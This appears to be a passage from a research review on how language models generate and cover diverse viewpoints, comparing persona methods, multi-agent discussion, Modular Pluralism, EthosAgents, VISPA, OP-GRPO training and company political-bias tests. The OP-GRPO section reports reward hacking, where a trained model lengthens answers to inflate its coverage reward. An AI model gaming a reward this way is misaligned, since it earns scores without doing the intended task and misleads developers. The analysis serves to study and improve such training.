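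### How different the formats' opinions are

Repeated questioning and discussion both gave more varied opinions than single calls, and Yao found that the two formats mostly gave different opinions. With the same five people, an average of 79% of the opinion clusters from one format had no close match in the other. When one set of plain answers is split randomly in half, about 30% of clusters go unmatched by chance, so Yao estimates that about half of the clusters are really new. The practical advice is to use several formats and merge the results.

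That estimate is probably too high. The 30% baseline comes from answers by an assistant with no persona, which repeat one another heavily. Opinions from personas vary more, so two runs of the same format would leave more of them unmatched. Two groups of five different people, all in single calls, had between 59% and 82% of their clusters unmatched, depending on the model. Running the same five people through the same format twice would give a better baseline.

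Without personas, where the baseline fits better, the difference between formats is smaller but still visible. About 39% of the clusters from single calls had no match in repeated questioning, and about 62% of those from repeated questioning had no match in single calls. So asking again probably brings out opinions that the first answer left out, and it takes little effort and no personas.

Some of the examples also raise the question of what counts as a new opinion. One asks what is wrong with capitalism, and another asks for an argument that AI image generators do not steal art. Both call for only one side, so variety in the answers means more arguments for that side and is little evidence of whether a model can cover the opposing one.

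### Why agents in a discussion converge

Discussion reduced the benefit of having different people, although in theory it should combine what they know. Yao counted distinct clusters in samples of equal size and found that full life stories raised the count by 82% in repeated questioning, 46% in single calls and only 15% in discussions.

The comparison is slightly uneven because discussions had five people and the other formats had 20, and a larger group naturally brings more kinds of opinion. But the transcripts also show agents adopting one another's framing. On the question about assertive women, the speakers in one discussion settled on a shared account in which boys learn gender roles in childhood, the media reinforce them, and exposure to strong women is the solution. When interviewed separately, the same people talked about insecurity, power in relationships and how schools treat girls.

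Yao also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to test whether a better instruction would prevent this. Yao kept the first round of each discussion the same and changed only the instruction for the second and third rounds.

| Instruction | Opinions per question | Mean pairwise distance | Clusters in samples of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the discussion | 72 | 0.723 | 57.3 |
| Seek agreement | 95 | 0.690 | 45.9 |
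| Bring out disagreements | 120 | 0.716 | 56.9 |
| Add a viewpoint nobody has given | 80 | 0.680 | 57.1 |

No instruction made the opinions more varied than simply continuing did. Yao attributes this to later speakers responding to what is already there. A rebuttal stays on the subject of the point it rebuts, and a request for something new mostly brings caveats and special cases. This seems plausible, but the conclusion that more opinions are not more diverse needs a qualification. The instruction to disagree produced 68% more opinions, with about the same variety as before. The total number of distinct opinions, which is what matters for coverage, was therefore probably higher.

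Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, studied convergence among AI agents discussing yes-or-no questions. They used 710 personal quarrels from Reddit, on which human judges disagreed, and 1,044 news stories about public issues. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position, then took part in three rounds of discussion. In most experiments, all the agents in a group were copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5).

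The agents' positions grew more alike with each round, and the agents stopped mentioning some facts. The researchers had marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue. By the third round, the groups had stopped mentioning between 22% and 73% of the critical facts, depending on the model and the set-up. Interaction caused much of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents wrote three rounds on the news stories without seeing one another's replies, they lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% when every agent saw all the replies. The remaining facts were more general than the lost ones, which suggests that agents were summarising one another.

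Another cause is that copies of a model have the same leanings. In 59% to 76% of cases, the majority position after the discussion matched the answer the model gave when asked directly, compared with 50% expected by chance. An assigned position seems to weaken as the model responds to other agents, and the model's own preference returns. Agents told to be stubborn kept their differences much better but kept hardly any more of the facts.

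A group that mixed different models did about as well as one would expect from its members, though Wan and colleagues conclude that such a mixture can slow the loss of critical facts. After three rounds, the group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents still mentioned 60% of the critical facts in the news stories. Groups made up of only one of these models mentioned 32%, 65% and 72%, which average 56%.

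A fact counts as lost if nobody repeats it in the latest round, even if it is still in the transcript. A system that reads the whole discussion could recover it. This suggests collecting opinions from every round, as Yao did, instead of asking the group for a conclusion. Having people answer before they see anyone else's reply would also preserve their initial views.

### Personas that stand for groups

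Personas can misrepresent a group by making its members too alike or by exaggerating how they differ from everyone else. For example, 60% of white evangelical Protestants call assisted death morally wrong. If every evangelical persona condemns it, the simulation leaves out the other 40%. The collection may still look balanced because an atheist persona supplies the permissive view, but it would miss reasons that an evangelical who accepts assisted death might give and an atheist wouldn't.

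*Emulate or Estimate?* provides reasonable evidence of exaggeration, since aligned models speaking as members of groups roughly doubled the real differences between those groups. Yao cites Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who argue that language models standing in for human participants can misportray identity groups and make their members seem too alike. Yao's own results are weaker evidence of this. Demographic details reduced variety on some models, as stereotyping would, but the change in the prompt's wording could have contributed.

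Labels also affect how agents treat one another. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, gave pairs of agents prepared answers to science questions and arguments about social issues, then changed only the gender or race in one agent's persona. On average, the most trusted persona persuaded the other agent 6.7 percentage points more often than the least trusted. With GPT-4o, a white persona persuaded the other agent 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 points less often than a persona of any other race. Agents were also more easily persuaded by others with the same persona as their own.

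This is a bias in who gets believed, and it doesn't show that the personas' opinions were stereotyped. But it matters when discussions are used to collect viewpoints. If agents defer to some labels more than others, the views left at the end will depend partly on which persona stated them. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it on newer ones.

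### From a collection of opinions to an answer

Turning a varied collection of opinions into a useful answer requires removing duplicates, choosing which views to include and stating the chosen views fairly in a few hundred words. The experiments here stop before that stage. With full life stories in single calls, DeepSeek produced about 188 opinions on each of Yao's questions, which fell into 139 clusters, far more than someone asking a chatbot about assisted death would want to read. Generating enough opinions may not be the main difficulty, since OvertonBench found only seven to ten clusters of people on a typical question, although it divided opinion differently.

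Choosing well also requires knowing which of the generated opinions people actually hold, and distances between embeddings don't measure that. Hayati and colleagues compared their model's output with human writing, but their crowd-workers were mostly white and university-educated, and the researchers left a comparison with surveys for future work.

Researchers could check the generated opinions by having people vote on them, as OvertonBench participants did on one another's statements. Opinions that nobody accepted would count against the model's validity. Finding opinions that many people accepted but none had thought to write would be a benefit of using a model. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a reference set depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them and how researchers handled disagreement among the judges. A language model can reasonably propose some of the viewpoints, but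 if it also judged them, a developer would be scoring it against opinions it could already produce.

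## Systems built to give many-sided answers

A varied collection of opinions doesn't much help someone who wants a single answer. Some researchers have built systems in which several models or personas write comments and another model merges them. Others have trained one model to write many-sided answers by itself. Both approaches have raised coverage on some tests, but a system that does well on one reference set often does much worse on another.

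### Six small models and a large one

In 2024, Feng and colleagues built Modular Pluralism, which later researchers often use as a point of comparison. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers take six copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and train each on a different collection of mostly American text. The collections cover left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. The results are called community models.
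2. Each community model writes a comment on the user's question.
3. A larger model receives the question and all six comments, and comments on the situation with their help. Its reply is the final answer.

The larger model needs no extra training, so the method also works with closed models such as ChatGPT. One test question was about taking down 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The output of one community model included the point that this could backfire by driving users to more hidden sites. The final answer included that point, along with free speech and private platforms' right to set rules.

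The table shows the average percentage of ValuePrism's listed values that the answers expressed, according to an entailment model.

| Large model | Plain question | Asked for diverse views | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.8 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.1 | – | 29.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.3 | – | 36.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 26.5 | 27.9 | 37.6 |

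Coverage rose substantially for every model except Llama 2 7B, which may have been too weak at summarising to merge six comments.

The size of these scores depends heavily on the entailment model. With ChatGPT as the large model, Modular Pluralism covered 29.0% of the values under the main entailment model and 54.9% under a second one. It was well ahead of the alternatives under both models, so the ranking seems more trustworthy than the percentages.

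Five people compared 100 pairs of answers, and GPT-4 compared 600. Modular Pluralism beat every alternative in both evaluations, including asking ChatGPT for diverse views. Its win rate against the strongest alternative was 16.5% higher in one evaluation and 45.8% higher in the other, but *Modular Pluralism* reports inconsistently which figure came from the human raters. The raters judged which answer better reflected pluralistic values, which is a vaguer question than whether an answer included their own view.

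### Adding a missing community

The main attraction of this design is that a developer who finds a group missing can train and add one more small model. Feng and colleagues tried this with one model trained on descriptions of Asian cultural norms and another trained on descriptions of African ones, and compared the system's answers with national survey results. Adding the Asian model reduced the distance between the answers and the survey results by 5.2% on average for Japan and India, and adding the African model reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. The distance for other countries stayed about the same.

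These improvements are modest, and they concern the distribution of multiple-choice answers, so they don't show that a written answer would include an African or Asian viewpoint it had previously left out. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing this. When the researchers combined the six political models with models for different continents, ChatGPT's coverage rose from 29.0% to 37.8%. The continental models alone gave 25.8%. Some of the gain may have come from having more comments to draw on, since the researchers didn't run a comparison that added the same number of models trained on unrelated text.

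Adding a community doesn't guarantee that its views reach the reader. Only 51.2% of the community models' comments left a detectable trace in the final answer. The rate was higher for models trained on social media (57.7%) than for the news models (44.7%), but the researchers found no significant bias against the left, centre or right.

About a third of the sentences in the final answers matched none of the comments, so the large model was adding material of its own. In one example, about killing an injured animal to end its suffering, none of the six comments called the act wrong, but the large model added the view that humans have no right to decide when an animal's life should end. The range of views in an answer can therefore come as much from the large model as from the communities.

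### Why the gains disappeared on health questions

Results on VITAL, the health benchmark by Shetty and colleagues, were much less favourable. They used a language model to pick health-related items from existing collections, including ValuePrism. People who checked a tenth of the items agreed that 80% of those were about health. Some of the disputed items, such as "Spanking my children", are only indirectly connected to health.

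The researchers tested Modular Pluralism with eight aligned models. Asking the large model for diverse views gave higher coverage than Modular Pluralism with all eight, and asking it the plain question gave higher coverage with seven. For example, in VITAL's situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", Modular Pluralism's answer mostly recommended getting medical advice and considering one's own health. The answer to a request for diverse views also discussed access to health care and cultural and religious beliefs.

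Length explains some of the difference. With ChatGPT as the large model, Modular Pluralism's answers averaged 5.2 sentences, compared with 11.6 for the request for diverse views, so Modular Pluralism had fewer chances to match a value. Shetty and colleagues also noticed that the large model often packed several arguments into one sentence, which can lower the entailment score. Dividing coverage by the number of sentences puts Modular Pluralism ahead with six of the eight models. This measure unfairly favors short answers, because each additional sentence tends to add less coverage, but it suggests that the original comparison underrated Modular Pluralism.

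Human raters also preferred the direct-request answers to Modular Pluralism's, though by a smaller margin than GPT-4 did, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

The merging step may be the weakest part of the system. The six comments together covered 47.8% of the listed values, while the final answers covered between 14.8% and 25.1%. Some loss is inevitable because six comments contain many more sentences than one answer. The researchers also think the large model's use of a comment depended on where the comment appeared in the prompt.

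### Generating roles for each question

The same study tried replacing the community models with ordinary models that spoke in assigned health-related roles. Comments from six roles covered 44.2% of the values, and comments from ten covered 49.4%, about the same as the six community models. This suggested that a developer might not need to train community models.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty et al., 2025) presents EthosAgents, a system built on this idea. For each question, a large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, generates six contrasting personas. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role in the situation. One is the Public Health Steward, a utilitarian who values collective wellbeing and feels a duty to reduce harm to the population. Qwen 2.5 7B then writes a moral comment of about 180 words from each persona's perspective,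 and the main model merges the six comments.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, went a step further and changed the model's internal state instead of giving it a persona. They start with a pool of 31 values, such as tradition, justice and honour. An entailment model picks the six most relevant to the question. For each one, the system adds a direction associated with that value to the numbers the model calculates while it writes:

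new state = old state + strength × value direction

The researchers find this direction by comparing the model's internal states on texts that differ only in their stance towards the value. The model writes a separate comment for each of the six values, because pushing it in several directions at once made its writing unstable. The main model then merges the comments as before.

The table shows the percentage of VITAL's values covered by each method.

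| Main model | Plain question | Asked for diverse views | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
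| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| *Average* | 26.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 | 29.9 | 36.4 |

EthosAgents beat Modular Pluralism with all seven models, but with four of them it did worse than simply asking the model for diverse views. Zhong and colleagues left that simple request out of their comparison, which makes their system look better than it is. Its only large gains were with the two Qwen models. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the paper gives 42.7% in one place and 25.5% in another, but it also reports a confidence interval of 41.2% to 42.7%, which suggests that the higher figure is roughly right.

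EthosAgents' advantage on general questions is also uncertain. With Llama 2 13B, it covered 30.0% of ValuePrism's values, while Modular Pluralism covered 22.2% when Zhong and colleagues ran it. But the original paper, *Modular Pluralism*, reported 29.4% for the same model on what seems to be nearly the same set of situations, which would leave almost no difference.

VISPA's results are stronger. It beat the simple request for diverse views with every model, though usually by only two or three points. Two volunteers from outside the project also compared answers to 100 health questions. They preferred VISPA in 65% of cases and Modular Pluralism in 34%. When the alternative was EthosAgents, they preferred VISPA in 55% of cases and EthosAgents in 15%, with ties in the other 30%. They didn't compare VISPA with the simple request, which would have been the most useful comparison for a developer.

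### Perspectives or just more values?

The VITAL benchmark's reference lists consist of values, rights and duties. EthosAgents' personas each come with a value and a right or duty, and under its instructions every comment should mention two or three moral values and any relevant rights or duties. EthosAgents therefore produces the kind of material that VITAL counts.

With Qwen 2.5 7B, EthosAgents covered 38.0% of the values with one persona, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six. Even with one persona, which presents a single perspective by design, it scored higher than the same model did when asked for diverse views (34.4%). One person can appeal to many values while arguing for a single conclusion, so covering many values isn't the same as representing people who disagree.

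Some of the six personas were also redundant. On a question about refusing to share junk food with a morbidly obese person, at least three emphasised health. Another spoke as a "Food Owner", a role few real people would recognise as theirs.

The choice of perspectives also seems to matter less than one might expect for VISPA. Zheng and colleagues compared their six selected values with six random ones across six main models. Average coverage was 36.7% with the selected values, 34.7% with the random ones, and 36.3% with a fixed set of ten general values. Asking the same models for diverse views gave 31.3%. Most of the gain over that baseline therefore doesn't depend on finding the values that people disagree about on a given question.

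The pool of values also includes toxicity and harmfulness, and harmfulness was one of the six selected for a question about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies. A coverage score can't show whether comments based on such values lead the final answer to include views that nobody would defend.

### Training one model to do it all

Fu and colleagues wanted a small model that gives a many-sided answer without help from other models and without being explicitly told to cover several viewpoints. Their training method, OP-GRPO (Overton Pluralistic Group Relative Policy Optimization), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones.

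The training data is a cleaned version of ValuePrism, with 30,781 situations and at least five perspectives on each. Every perspective has the same form, an opening phrase such as "In the perspective of Personal freedom" followed by an explanation. A larger model wrote 16,000 example answers from these lists, and the small model learned to imitate them. Each answer contains a list of perspectives in the same form and a readable summary for the user.

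In the second stage, the researchers trained the model with rewards on 12,000 situations. Software had to identify quickly which reference perspectives the model listed in each of a very large number of answers, so the researchers trained a small similarity model on 15,328 sets of three sentences: a perspective, a restatement of it and a different perspective. The similarity model learned to score the restatement as closer to the original than the different perspective.

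### A worked example of matching

Suppose the reference set for assisted death has three views, and the model being trained lists three perspectives. The similarity model gives these scores:

| Perspective in the answer | People may choose their own death | Taking a life is always wrong | The sick would come under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Adults may decide when to die | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
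| B. Our lives belong to us | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| C. Relatives may push patients into it | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The simplest method matches each perspective to its highest-scoring reference view if the score is at least 0.70. Each of the three perspectives has a match, so counting matches would give a coverage of 3/3, even though A and B are the same view and the answer omits the view that taking a life might be wrong.

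Fu and colleagues use one-to-one matching instead:

1. The highest score in the table is 0.91, so A matches the right to choose. The algorithm removes A's row and that view's column.
2. The highest remaining score is 0.78, so C matches the concern about pressure. The algorithm removes that row and column too.
3. Only B and the absolute prohibition remain, with a score of 0.47. This is below 0.70, so the matching stops.

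The answer covers two of the three views, for a coverage of 0.67.

In a test of matching paraphrases to their originals, one-to-one matching raised the share of lists that an untrained similarity model matched without error from 72.8% to 90.9%. With the trained similarity model, the share was 94.4%. Qwen3 8B, the best language model in the comparison, scored 81.6% and took about 16 times as long. These figures may be a little optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen the 0.70 threshold on the same test, and paraphrases are easier to match than views that a model puts in its own words.

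The way coverage was measured also affected what the model learned. On situations with five reference perspectives, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 54.6 after the full training, but only 39.4 without one-to-one matching. With neither one-to-one matching nor the trained similarity model, it scored 30.1, below the 33.2 it reached through prompting alone, so training with a poor measure of coverage can be worse than not training at all.

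### What the rewards encourage

Each answer's reward is the sum of three parts:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

The coverage reward rises in steps of 0.3 and reaches its maximum when the answer matches 80% of the reference perspectives. The uniqueness reward depends on the share of listed perspectives that are distinct from one another. The format reward depends on whether the answer follows the two-part layout and uses the same perspective names in the summary as in the list, and it includes a penalty for repeated lines.

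In the assisted death example, a coverage of 0.67 adds 1.2 to the score. If the similarity model classifies A and B as duplicates, two of the three perspectives are distinct, which adds another 0.1. Replacing B with the view that taking a life is always wrong would raise coverage to 1.0 and make all three perspectives distinct. The total, excluding format, would rise from 1.3 to 1.8.

The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training compares them:

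advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the starting model.

The reward has no term for validity. Suppose the improved answer adds a fourth perspective, that hospital wards should be quieter. This matches nothing in the reference set, but it differs from the other three perspectives, so the answer still scores 1.8. A model can therefore add irrelevant or indefensible views without lowering its reward, as long as they don't repeat one another.

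A printed example suggests that the trained model lists more perspectives than the reference set contains. The situation, playing video games when there is no work to do, has five reference perspectives. The model lists ten, so its validity can be at most 0.5. The unmatched perspectives aren't necessarily unreasonable, because a list of five is bound to leave some out, but the reward doesn't distinguish sensible additions from bad ones.

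### In-domain and out-of-domain results

Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on 2,000 held-out situations from the cleaned ValuePrism data and on their adapted version of OvertonBench. In the table, "prompted" means the researchers explicitly asked for several perspectives. The ValuePrism figures are average entailment probabilities, in per cent.

| Model | ValuePrism: prompted | ValuePrism: trained | OvertonBench: prompted | OvertonBench: trained |
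|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3 14B | 39.2 | – | 0.389 | – |

On the ValuePrism test, even the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4. This is probably because training taught it to write in terms of the values, rights and duties on the test's list, not because such a small model knows more about moral disagreement. GPT-5.4's prompt asked for historical, technical and economic angles, which matched that list poorly. Asking it for values, rights and duties would have been a fairer test.

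The training carried over to OvertonBench, where all four trained models scored higher than their prompted versions. But the gains were much smaller, at 8% to 27%, compared with 72% to 115% on the ValuePrism test. The trained Qwen3 8B fell behind GPT-5.4 by 0.013, which is equivalent to less than one fully covered question out of 60 and too small to show which model is better. Matching a much larger model would still be impressive for an eight-billion-parameter model.

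The trained models still outperformed prompted ones when the researchers used two other entailment models and when they translated the questions into Chinese. The improvement therefore isn't an artefact of one entailment model or of English wording. But these checks all used the same kind of reference perspectives, so they provide little evidence of how the models would do against opinions from another source.

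### What the changed judge measures

These OvertonBench scores should not be compared with the original ones, because Fu and colleagues had the judge look for one perspective that matches a person's opinion instead of rating how well the whole answer represents that person. The judge gives a 5 if that perspective is strong, explicit and central, a 4 if it is clear and sufficiently prominent, and a 3 if it is diluted or buried.

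Someone who thinks assisted death is always wrong might give a 3 to an answer that states this view clearly alongside four others, but the new instructions call for at least a 4. Since 4 is the threshold for counting a group as covered, the new instructions could cause a group to be counted as covered even if the answer stays the same.

The new version is arguably closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, but nobody seems to have checked the new judge's ratings against ratings from people who had answered the same question. The scores are still useful for comparing systems that the same judge rated.

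### Longer answers as a way to earn reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated instead of doing the intended task. When most of the reward is for coverage, an obvious way to do this is to write longer answers.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with and without the uniqueness reward. The two versions wrote answers of similar length for about the first 20 training steps. After that, answers kept getting longer without the reward but levelled off with it. The researchers set no length penalty, only a very high limit of 8,000 tokens.

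They also tried giving uniqueness more weight. The table shows the results on situations with five and ten reference perspectives.

| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Coverage score, five | Coverage score, ten | Distinct perspectives, five | Distinct perspectives, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uniqueness reward | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
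| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0% | 99.2% |

The researchers interpret the growing length as an attempt to inflate coverage. This is plausible, but the longer answers scored no higher on the final entailment test (53.9 against 54.6). If the model was exploiting the reward, the extra perspectives may have matched reference sentences closely enough to pass the similarity threshold without expressing the same view.

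Too much weight on uniqueness reduced coverage, which fell by about ten points at equal weights. The uniqueness reward depends on the share of perspectives that are distinct, so an answer with only one perspective would get full marks. The easiest way to keep that share high is to list fewer perspectives.

Penalizing perspectives that match nothing in the reference set would address padding more directly, but like any validity score, it would also penalize reasonable views missing from that set.

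### Cost

Feng and colleagues estimate that running six community models of seven billion parameters each adds about 10% to the compute needed to run a 405-billion-parameter model (6 × 7 / 405). By the same arithmetic, the six models would add 300% for the 14-billion-parameter model that Fu and colleagues used for merging, which is much less acceptable. EthosAgents avoids training community models and generates its six comments in 6.0 seconds, compared with 6.1 seconds using community models. The 6.0 seconds exclude the time DeepSeek-R1 needs to generate the personas, though a developer could prepare some of them in advance.

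OP-GRPO needs most of its computing power up front. Training the 8B version took eight high-end Nvidia processors, but afterwards a single small model writes the answer. The three smaller trained models average 314 to 349 tokens per answer, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism. These figures count only the summary, though. The model first writes a list of perspectives, which in the printed examples is roughly as long as the summary, so the real difference in length is smaller.

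### Control over who is represented

Modular Pluralism gives a developer the most visible control, since anyone can inspect the list of communities and add or remove one. But Jo points out that the system assumes each community model represents its population well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. For example, a model trained on right-leaning news has learned what journalists wrote, which may differ from what conservative voters think. This openness also makes misuse easier, and *Modular Pluralism* warns that someone could add a model trained on hateful social media posts.

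EthosAgents uses a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to select the relevant perspectives for each question. This is flexible, but no community has any say in the selection, and a view that the model rarely generates will probably be missing. VISPA's list of 31 values is easier to inspect and extend, although a value such as honour doesn't correspond to any particular group.

OP-GRPO builds the choice of perspectives into the model's weights. To add a missing one, a developer would have to write it into the reference perspectives for many situations and retrain the model. Users can't see which perspectives the training favoured. Any lean in ValuePrism towards the values of majority groups will probably carry over to the trained model.

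### Dependence on the reference set

OP-GRPO depends most directly on its reference set, because the same kind of list supplies both the training reward and the main test score. Modular Pluralism's community models don't use such a list, but their performance still varies greatly between tests, from large gains on general situations to losses on health questions.

OvertonBench is the only test of these systems that uses opinions people wrote for themselves, and the adapted version gives the best available comparison between the two designs. The trained Qwen3 8B beat Modular Pluralism on that version by 0.039, despite using one small model instead of seven. This is decent evidence for training, although the comparison covers only 60 questions. But GPT-5.4 did at least as well as either with just a prompt, and in VITAL, asking for diverse views also beat both Modular Pluralism and EthosAgents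 on average. A developer who already has a strong model should probably try a good prompt first, and build one of these systems only if it covers more of the views people hold than the prompt does.

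## Coverage, political neutrality and the tests developers run

The companies behind the leading chatbots publish tests for political bias but not for viewpoint coverage. These tests mostly check whether a model treats opposing sides alike, and a model can do that while leaving out many of the views people hold.

Suppose a chatbot says that the sensible policy on assisted death is to allow it for the terminally ill, with strict checks. Many readers would find this moderate, but it includes only one of the five views in the earlier reference set, so its coverage is 0.2. If the chatbot said only that the issue is complex and deserves careful thought, its coverage would be 0. An answer that set out all five views would have a coverage of 1.0, but if it gave three paragraphs to the right to choose and one sentence to each of the others, opponents of assisted death could fairly call it slanted.

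### How Americans judge the slant of AI answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by asking readers about it. For their study, Model Slant, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans compare the anonymised answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

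*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. Readers perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the most neutral.

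One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning.

The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. Readers found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, and perceived slant fell most among Republicans. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides, so the instruction can evidently produce answers that cover the two main positions well. But the researchers measured perceived slant and didn't count views. The neutral answers also used words like "balance" and "complex" more often, which a model can do without adding arguments.

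### Slant and coverage in seven models

OvertonBench took its 15 political questions from Model Slant, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare perceived slant with coverage for the seven models in both studies. Models whose answers seemed less slanted tended to have lower OvertonScores, with a correlation of −0.41. o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and ranked as the second most slanted on the Model Slant leaderboard.

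Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a single centrist or generic answer that omits minority views, while a model that presents several views may look biased by comparison. They describe this as a potential trade-off between neutrality and pluralism.

Seven models are far too few to establish a trade-off. With seven data points, a correlation of −0.41 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.89 to +0.50. If slant and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 36% of the time. The researchers also report a Kendall correlation of −0.24, which implies that the model with higher coverage was the more slanted one in 13 of the 21 pairs. The one-person clusters also make the coverage scores noisy.

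Meta says that Llama 4 responds with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but Llama 4 had slightly lower coverage on both the political and the everyday questions. The differences are too small to show that reducing the lean lowered coverage, and there is no sign that it raised it.

### OpenAI's political bias evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI worded each topic in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, the neutral question on the US border asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one says the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

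- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering perspectives asymmetrically
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Only asymmetric coverage concerns the range of views in an answer. The grader penalises answers that emphasise one perspective or omit others when several legitimate ones exist, unless the user asked for one side. This is fairly close to Overton pluralism, but OpenAI doesn't describe a list of legitimate perspectives for each question. The grader therefore has to identify what is missing, and might well pass an answer that includes only two of five reasonable positions.

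The different wordings test symmetry. OpenAI wants a model's reasoning, facts and coverage to stay neutral whichever way the question leans, so the wordings also partly test for sycophancy.

The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was greater on charged questions, particularly liberal ones. The three most common faults were asymmetric coverage, stating personal opinions and amplifying the user's stance.

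OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were about a contested political question, that rate could be as high as 10%.

### Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's responses to opposite requests, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican health policy. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses on three measures. Even-handedness means that the two responses in a pair have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The opposing-perspectives measure is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side, including through caveats. The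 third measure counts refusals.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Even-handedness measures symmetry between a model's answers to opposing requests. If a model writes a persuasive essay for assisted death and an equally good one against it, the pair is even-handed, although each reader sees only one side. Gemini scored highest for even-handedness but was one of the two models that mentioned opposing views least often.

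The opposing-perspectives measure is closer to coverage, but it is coarse. The grader estimates the probability that a response presents opposing views, and Anthropic converts this to a yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5. A response with one clear counterargument can therefore count as much as one that sets out five positions. A low score isn't always a fault, because many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay or a funny story, and someone who requests an essay for one side may not want the other side's case in it.

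Later Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In a September 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety), Anthropic reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and for help persuading the user of a position, so it doesn't show that answers to open questions cover more views. Anthropic also says that on its website, Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, acknowledged opposing perspectives more often than any other recent Claude model.

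### Companies grading themselves

In *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), Hall objects to both tests because the companies use their own models as graders. He argues that a model may not detect a bias it shares, and that the public has little reason to trust a company's grades for its own products.

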